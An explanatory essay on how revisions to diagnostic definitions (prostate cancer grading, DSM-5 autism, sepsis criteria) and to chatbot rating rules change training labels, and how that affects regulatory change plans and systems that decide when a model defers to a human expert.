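The team should write down its plan before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose the edition or the cases that make the model look best. The Swedish researchers did this for their archive of old slides. Their protocol, *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, lists detection of cribriform patterns as a separate objective. A separate result for that feature would be particularly useful if the grading of cribriform glands changed again, as it did in 2014.

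### What American regulators require

In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it again. For AI devices, the company can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes future changes, and once the FDA has authorised it, the company can make those changes without a new application.

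The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan: a list of specific changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version, dated August 2025, keeps this structure. The guidance isn't binding, but a company with an authorised plan must follow that plan, and the FDA can take legal action over devices that depart from it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the final version also explains which changes still need a new application.

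These rules govern changes that a company makes to its device. A new WHO edition changes the reference standard but not the device, so it doesn't by itself trigger the process. The FDA's examples of retraining triggers are a certain amount of new data, observed drift and a fixed schedule. A company that wants a revised definition to count as a trigger should include it in the plan.

In its 2024 text, the FDA suggests that companies explain how uncertain the reference standard for an update is and whether it differs from the one used for the original authorisation. The agency also says that the device and an imperfect reference standard may make the same mistakes. If they do, the measured accuracy will be too high.

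A plan can cover a new definition only if the company can describe the change in advance. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test, so a promise to adopt whatever the next edition contains would probably be too vague. A company whose model measures gland features could instead specify how it would recalculate the grades if one listed feature moved from pattern 3 to pattern 4, which test slides it would use, and what score the new version would have to reach. If the new version fell short, the company couldn't release it under the plan.

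The device must also keep the same intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The company can release the new version if it only gives fewer false alarms, as planned. The plan doesn't cover adding a new approved use, such as predicting instability before it starts, even if the retrained software turns out to do this. A model authorised to detect "prostate cancer" might have a similar problem if Grade Group 1 were no longer called cancer, because the term would then refer to a smaller group of patients.

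An update can also affect people who already have a result. The FDA asks companies to consider whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version, and whether they will tell patients and doctors if a result changes in a way that matters for care. If a man chose surveillance because the old version put his biopsy in Grade Group 1, a new result of Grade Group 2 could be a reason to discuss treatment again.

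## Deciding when to defer to experts, in medicine and in other fields

A model that passes its retest will still be less reliable on some slides than on others, so a laboratory has to decide which cases the model classifies alone and which go to a pathologist. Learning to defer means training a system to make that choice. The standard rule compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's, and revising a diagnostic definition can change both probabilities.

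### The deferral rule

For each image *x*, the model gives every possible label a probability, and the highest of these is its estimated chance of being right. The system also estimates how often the expert is right about similar images. It passes the case on when

P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ highest P(label | *x*)

If the model assigns its diagnosis a probability of 80% and the pathologist gets 85% of such slides right, the pathologist reads the slide. If the probability is 95%, the model classifies the slide alone. A pathologist can do better than even a perfectly trained model, because they may know the patient's history or order another stain.

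*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a common way to train a system that can either diagnose a case or defer to an expert. The method treats "defer" as one more possible answer beside the diagnoses. Training raises the score of the correct label on every case, and also raises the score of "defer" on cases where the expert's answer was correct. In use, the system defers when "defer" scores at least as high as every diagnosis. Each training case therefore needs an image, the expert's answer and a label that counts as correct.

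### Experts whose reliability changes

Most of these systems assume that an expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their system estimates how reliable the expert is now from whether the expert was right on earlier cases.

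They compared it with an ordinary system that ignores time. The tasks were naming objects in photographs, finding abnormalities on chest X-rays, and classifying tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The table gives accuracy for photographs and tweets, and AUC for X-rays.

| Task | Simulated expert | Ignoring time | Using the expert's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Follows annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
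| Photographs | Follows annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Follows annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Tires over the week, general patients | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays | Tires over the week, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Tweets | Gets steadily worse | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets | Warms up, then tires | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets | Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

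The gains are consistent, but the experts in the table are simulated. For the X-rays, the team also exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. The best evidence from real people comes from the photographs. When the team replayed the three annotators' actual answers, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

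Most of the improvement on photographs came from learning when each annotator's performance usually declined. Withholding all feedback about the annotator's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the annotator departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives it only for cases that it passes to the annotator. If the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sometimes deferring to check.

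They assume throughout that the correct answer for a given image stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for photographs of cats and for the scans a radiologist reads in a day, but it fails when a committee revises the definition of a disease.

### When the correct answer changes

Suppose the only possible answers are "cancer" and "not cancer", and the model is 90% sure about a certain kind of boundary lesion. Under the old edition it was right about 90% of them. A revision then reverses the correct answer for 40% of these lesions, and whether it reverses a lesion has nothing to do with whether the model was wrong about it. The model is now right if it was right before and the answer stayed the same, or if it was wrong before and the answer was reversed:

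0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The case should now go to a pathologist who classifies 75% of these lesions correctly under the new edition. But a deferral rule trained on old labels still estimates that the model has a 90% chance of being right, so it leaves the case with the model.

More feedback can make this worse if the team goes on checking the pathologist against old labels. Suppose the pathologist's mistakes are also unrelated to the revision. Someone who is right 75% of the time under the new edition will match the old labels only

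0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

of the time. A pathologist who used to match 75% of the old labels would seem to have become much less reliable just by adopting the new edition. A system like the one Mou and colleagues built would respond as it does to fatigue and pass on fewer cases, when it should be passing on more.

The team needs only a rough estimate of *f*, the share of reversed answers. The model's chance of being right is now 0.9 − 0.8*f*, which is below 75% whenever *f* is more than about 19%. If specialists reread 50 of these lesions under the new edition and the answer changes for 20, the true share is plausibly between 28% and 54%. Even at 28%, the model would be right only 68% of the time, so the 50 rereadings would be enough to justify sending these cases to the pathologist.

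Deferring is the best option only while the team knows roughly how many answers have changed but not which ones. If all the reversed lesions share a feature that the model can recognise, the team can reverse the model's answer for those lesions. The model's accuracy then goes back to 90%, and it can keep diagnosing the cases instead of deferring to experts.

The team should also find out which edition the pathologist follows. A pathologist who still applies the old edition and is right 90% of the time by its standard will also be right only 58% of the time under the new one.

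### Which expert should get the case

Skin specialists diagnose melanoma more readily than general pathologists do. According to Elder, the two groups differ only on lesions that could be either severely abnormal moles or very thin melanomas without dividing cells.

In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) compared the two groups using the 187 pathologists' readings from the American skin study. The table shows how often a single reading differed from the reference diagnosis.

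| Reference diagnosis | General pathologists | Skin specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately abnormal mole | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 67.1% | 48.1% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 66.2% | 43.5% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 29.4% | 25.7% |

A deferral system trained on these labels would send borderline lesions to specialists. But three experienced pathologists made the reference diagnoses. If they share the specialists' lower threshold for melanoma, specialists will match them more often whether or not that threshold is better. The results for harmless moles fit this explanation. General pathologists misclassified 6.5% of them, compared with 7.8% for all participants, so specialists must have misclassified more.

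The choice of expert therefore depends on what the model should predict. Specialists are the right people to ask if it should predict the diagnosis a specialist panel would give. If it should predict harm, the study can't show which group's diagnoses are the better guide, because it has no data on patient outcomes. Elder suggests that greater sensitivity to early melanoma may contribute to overdiagnosis. If so, sending every doubtful lesion to a specialist could lead to more of it.

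Piepkorn and colleagues also simulated several rules for getting a second opinion, which are deferral rules for people. A third pathologist read the case if the first two disagreed.

| Which lesions get a second opinion | Readings that differ from the reference |
|---|---|
| None | 47.9% |
| All | 44.8% |
| Those first diagnosed as melanoma, including in situ | 48.5% |
| Those on which the first pathologist wanted one | 45.5% |

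The error rates are high because the test set contained far more difficult lesions than routine work does, but the comparison between rules is still useful. Pathologists' own doubt was a fairly good guide to which cases needed a second opinion. They wanted one on 43% of their readings, and getting one for those readings produced about three-quarters of the improvement that came from reviewing everything.

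Reviewing only the lesions first diagnosed as melanoma brought no improvement. This rule can correct a false alarm but not a missed melanoma, because nobody rechecks a lesion that the first pathologist called harmless. The share of thin invasive melanomas that received too mild a diagnosis rose from 48.1% to 54.4% under this rule. A hospital that asks pathologists to check only a model's positive results could create the same imbalance.

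### What the expert is being asked

A pathologist may have to answer several questions about a case, and isn't equally qualified to answer all of them. One example is a prostate biopsy that might contain a few small cribriform glands.

| Question | Whom to ask | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the slide show small cribriform glands? | Whoever recognises them most reliably | More readings, more tissue or a stain |
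| Which Grade Group does ISUP 2019 give such a tumour? | The published rules, or the committee if they are unclear | Apply the rules again to the same findings |
| Should Grade Group 1 count as cancer? | A committee that hears from patients as well as doctors | Evidence about outcomes and the effects of the name |

Learning to defer works best for features visible on the slide, such as glands, because they stay the same when the diagnostic categories are revised. A team can measure how often each pathologist recognises these features and keep using that figure after the next edition of the classification comes out.

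Applying the definition is a different skill. Once someone has recorded the glands and their proportions, a computer can often work out the grade. A pathologist who has spent twenty years using an earlier edition may even be at a disadvantage. When the rules don't cover a case, a pathologist has to make a judgement, and the system should record it as that person's reading of the rules.

The deferral rule can't be used to choose the definition, because it depends on the probability that an expert is right, and there are no correct labels from which to calculate that probability. A model could predict that most pathologists would keep the word "cancer" for Grade Group 1, since most of those in the Genitourinary Pathology Society's survey opposed changing it, but that wouldn't establish whether the word should be kept. Pathologists know the biology best, but the decision also depends on how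 patients react to the word and how much overtreatment is acceptable.

If a dataset records only "cancer" or "not cancer", a system can't determine whether a case was difficult because the gland was hard to interpret or because the diagnostic rule was unclear. If the dataset recorded the findings, the edition of the criteria and the final category separately, the system could refer the first kind of case to a specialist and the second to the committee that sets the criteria.

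### Psychiatry: one autism diagnosis in place of three

Psychiatrists in many countries use the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines most disorders by behaviour and symptoms. In 2013 its fifth edition, DSM-5, combined autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified (PDD-NOS) into one diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder. PDD-NOS had been a category for people who did not fit the others.

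DSM-5 merged the three diagnoses but also changed the criteria, so a lookup table can't fully convert the old labels. A person now needs all three of the listed social difficulties and at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour. People with an established diagnosis of one of the old conditions could keep an autism diagnosis automatically. A child with an old diagnosis could therefore qualify while another child with the same behaviour and no earlier diagnosis did not.

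The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measured the effect of the revision by having clinicians apply both editions of the DSM to stored evaluations of eight-year-olds. Baio, Wiggins and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, report an overlap of about 86% between the two groups of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. Some of this agreement came from carrying old labels forward, because a child could count as a DSM-5 case just by having an earlier diagnosis on file. *Comparison of autism spectrum disorder surveillance status* describes a similar exercise in Atlanta, in which kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.63 when the researchers excluded children who qualified only in that way.

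The change in definition affected younger children more. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* reports that, of 1,237 children who met either definition, 18.9% met only the old one and 2.3% met only the new one. One reason may be that fewer four-year-olds had an existing diagnosis to carry over.

The effect also varied greatly across the old categories. *Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study* covers 176 children whom psychologists assessed under both editions.

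| Old diagnosis | Children | Still had autism under DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic disorder | 61 | 56 (92%) |
| Asperger's disorder | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| PDD-NOS | 32 | 5 (16%) |

None of the other 78 children gained a diagnosis, so the formula for the boundary lesion, which assumes that answers change in both directions, doesn't apply. If a model is 90% sure that a child has PDD-NOS, and the only alternative is no autism diagnosis, the chance that the child has autism under DSM-5 is about 0.9 × 0.16, or 14%. The 16% comes from just 32 children, but even a rough figure shows that a lookup table would be a poor guide for new patients.

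Researchers were still using the old categories ten years after DSM-5 abolished them. In 2023, in *Machine Learning Differentiation of Autism Spectrum Sub-Classifications*, Thapa, Garikipati and colleagues trained a model to sort people into the three old autism diagnoses or none. They had data on 38,560 people and chose the old edition because they had little access to DSM-5 diagnoses. The model classified 80.5% of people correctly, and for another 12.6% it mistook one of the three autism diagnoses for another. Merging the three would make those answers correct and raise the score to about 93%, with no change in the model. The new score would still not measure how well the model classifies people near the new boundary.

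The CDC has a related problem with software that could help it count autism cases. Maenner, Yeargin-Allsopp and colleagues (2016), in *Development of a Machine Learning Algorithm for the Surveillance of Autism*, trained a classifier on the words in 5,396 evaluations of 1,162 children. The labels were from 2008, although the paper came out three years after DSM-5. Clinicians could relabel the written evaluations, as the later CDC study shows, but only for behaviour that someone had written down.

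Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, argues that psychiatric models trained on DSM labels are "expert mimicry" and can never be more valid than the clinicians' judgements. High accuracy shows only that the model reproduces the categories, whatever their faults. The argument is right about faults that all the clinicians share but too strong in general, because a model can average out random mistakes and so apply the DSM's criteria more accurately than a single clinician. Van Oosterzee recommends predicting the course of the illness or the response to treatment instead, and contrasts psychiatry with cancer, where faster diagnosis can clearly help. That contrast holds for a large invasive tumour, but faster diagnosis of melanoma in situ or Grade Group 1 prostate disease may not help the patient.

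Psychiatry makes it easy to separate a patient's symptoms from the diagnostic rules. *Machine-actionable criteria chart the symptom space of mental disorders* (Strasser-Kirchweger, Kutil and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns DSM-5 criteria into logical rules without machine learning. For major depression, it requires at least five of nine symptoms, at least one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. A clinician still has to judge whether the patient has lost interest. Once that judgement is recorded, the program can apply the rule. If a later edition used the same symptoms, only the rule would need to change.

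The program can also expose faults in a definition. When Strasser-Kirchweger and colleagues entered the US National Academies' definition of long COVID, the rules for depressive and anxiety disorders largely covered it. Even the most skilled clinician could not reliably separate the conditions on those criteria alone. In such a case, a system should report the overlap instead of looking for a better expert.

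### Sepsis: labels calculated from hospital records

In 2016, the definition of sepsis changed from one based on inflammation to one based on organ failure. The effect on labels depended on how ill the patients were. Abe, Yamakawa and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units*, applied both definitions to 618 patients with infections in 22 Japanese units.

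| | Old definition | 2016 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 530 | 569 |
| Patients with septic shock | 297 | 109 |
| Share of sepsis patients with shock who died in hospital | 27.1% | 34.0% |

The two definitions give similar totals for sepsis, and 501 patients met both. But the number of patients classified as having septic shock, the most dangerous form, fell by almost two-thirds. At least 188 of the 297 patients who had shock under the old definition did not meet the new one. *Characteristics of Sepsis-2 septic shock patients* (Vermassen, Decruyenaere and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same revision removed only 233 of 1,198 patients (19.4%) in a Belgian intensive care unit. If a team used the Belgian figure to set a rule for when a model in Japan should defer to experts, it would leave far too many cases to an outdated model.

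It is less clear that the revision picked out the right patients. In the Japanese study, five of the 29 patients who met only the old definition of sepsis died, compared with three of the 68 who met only the new one. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the patients added in 2016 were in more danger than those removed.

Sepsis labels also differ from cancer labels in who makes them. Hospital records seldom contain a reliable sepsis diagnosis, so researchers often have a computer apply the definition to blood tests and vital signs. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) warns that this can be circular, because a model given the same measurements that produced the label may do little more than reapply the definition.

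When a formula calculates the label, a system deciding whether to defer to a doctor treats the doctor's "chance of being right" as the chance of agreeing with the formula. Suppose a new drug is making a patient's kidneys fail while the patient is also taking antibiotics. The computer may label this as sepsis and count a doctor who disagrees as wrong. The computer should apply the formula, but the doctor is better placed to judge whether an infection caused the organ failure.

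Small choices matter even within one definition, as the title of *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) indicates. *Data-driven discovery of a novel sepsis pre-shock state predicts impending septic shock* reports that the older labels switched on and off much more often than the 2016 ones, because any new measurement could change an older label. The 2016 definition uses the worst values from the previous 24 hours.

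The clearest test of a model comes from Mass General Brigham, a group of American hospitals. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated a widely used model from the software company Epic, which they had trained on local patients with the 2016 definition of sepsis. They scored the same predictions for 198,494 hospital visits against each of three definitions in current use.

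| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (2016) | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Rating the quality of hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, which it had not been trained on, but its alarms were correct less often under SEP-1 than under the 2016 definition. At cut-offs chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 6.8% of the patients it flagged had sepsis under SEP-1, compared with 11.4% under the 2016 definition, partly because fewer patients meet SEP-1. A deferral rule needs this kind of probability, which AUC doesn't measure. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review, accordingly treats the definitions as different targets.

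The 2016 definition of sepsis requires a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score for the failure of six organ systems. In October 2025 experts published a new version of the score, so sepsis labels have changed again even though the wording of the definition has not. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, recalculated the score hour by hour for 74,615 patients in American and Dutch databases.

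| Sepsis according to | Share of patients | Died in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 45.2% | 15.6% |
| New score only | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Old score only | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Neither | 44.5% | 6.7% |

About one patient in ten changed category. Those who gained the label died at nearly the same rate as those who lost it, so the new score changed which patients got the label without clearly improving the selection. Zhu and colleagues advise hospitals to use both scores until experts agree on updated criteria. A deferral system could call a doctor when the two scores disagree.

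No pathologist had to reread anything for this study, which makes sepsis much easier to relabel than cancer. But when a measurement was missing and no earlier value existed, the calculation followed the scoring rules and treated that organ as healthy, so an untested patient can look the same as one who tested normal.

### The rules for rating AI answers

Companies that build chatbots write rules for what counts as a good answer. People called raters compare or score answers by these rules, and the company uses their ratings to train the next model. The ratings are labels, and revising the rules is like publishing a new edition of a diagnostic classification.

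OpenAI published the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, in May 2024 and released a revised version in February 2025. The 2024 version ruled out erotica and extreme gore, which the 2025 version allows in some contexts, including creative writing. Suppose a rater in 2024 compared two responses to a request for a gruesome battle scene, one that wrote it and one that declined. Preferring the refusal was correct under the 2024 version but could be wrong under the 2025 version. If both years' ratings remain in the training data, the model will learn a blend of the two standards, as it would from two editions of a cancer classification.

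Raters can even follow different rules within one project. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, raters put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A model could therefore lose marks for behaviour that its training had rewarded. The published results don't isolate the effect of this mismatch.

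Companies rarely release their ratings with the version of the rules attached, so there are few published figures here like those for autism and sepsis. A company could easily produce them by having raters judge a sample of old answers under the new rules and counting how many preferences changed. A second group would judge the same answers under the old rules, because otherwise the company might mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the revision. Mou and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgements of abusive language shift between sessions even when nobody has announced a new rule.

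Suppose 1% of all preferences in the sample have changed, but 40% of those about violent fiction have. The company can keep most of its old ratings and send new requests for violent fiction to people who know the current rules. The overall average would hide the problem, just as overall accuracy hides a model's mistakes on boundary lesions.

As in pathology, the right person to ask depends on the question. A chemist can judge whether an answer contains working instructions for making a poison. The people who wrote the rules can explain whether such an answer is allowed in a novel. Neither has special authority over whether the rule is good, since the rule also affects users and the public. Raters who dislike a rule and follow their own view may be making a reasonable moral judgement, but their labels no longer record whether the answer follows the rule.

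### What carries over from cancer

In all these fields, teams have to compare the model's chance of being right with the expert's under the same edition of the categories, so they need to know which edition each label followed. The fields differ in how easily someone can replace an outdated label and in whether later events can show that it was wrong.

| Field | What someone can re-examine | What may be missing | Later outcome |
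|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | The slide and any stored tissue | Tissue nobody sampled, tests nobody ran | Spread or death, often after many years |
| Autism | Written evaluations | Behaviour nobody recorded | None that settles the diagnosis |
| Sepsis | Measurements taken hour by hour | Tests nobody ordered | Recovery or death, usually within weeks |
| AI answers | The whole conversation | What the user intended or did next | Sometimes, for example whether a program runs |

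Stored tissue gives pathology an advantage over psychiatry. A laboratory can cut a new slice from a tumour removed in 2009 and run a test that didn't exist then. A psychiatrist who assesses a sixteen-year-old today can't observe how the patient behaved at four.

Outcomes are known sooner in sepsis than in cancer, so a team can find out within months whether a revision reclassified the patients most likely to die. But outcomes don't prove who had sepsis, because people in intensive care die of many things and treatment can save someone who did have it. In autism, a child's later progress can show whether support helped, but not whether the child met the right definition at age four.

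AI answers are the easiest to re-examine, because the text that the rater saw is usually saved in full. The company also controls the rules, the ratings and the training, so it can give every rating a version number, which a hospital can't do retrospectively for its archive from the 1990s. But old ratings apply to answers from old models. If the current model no longer writes anything like them, rating its new answers may be a better use of the experts' time than correcting the old labels. In cancer, correcting the old labels is often the better use of their time, because old slides come with long follow-up of the patients.
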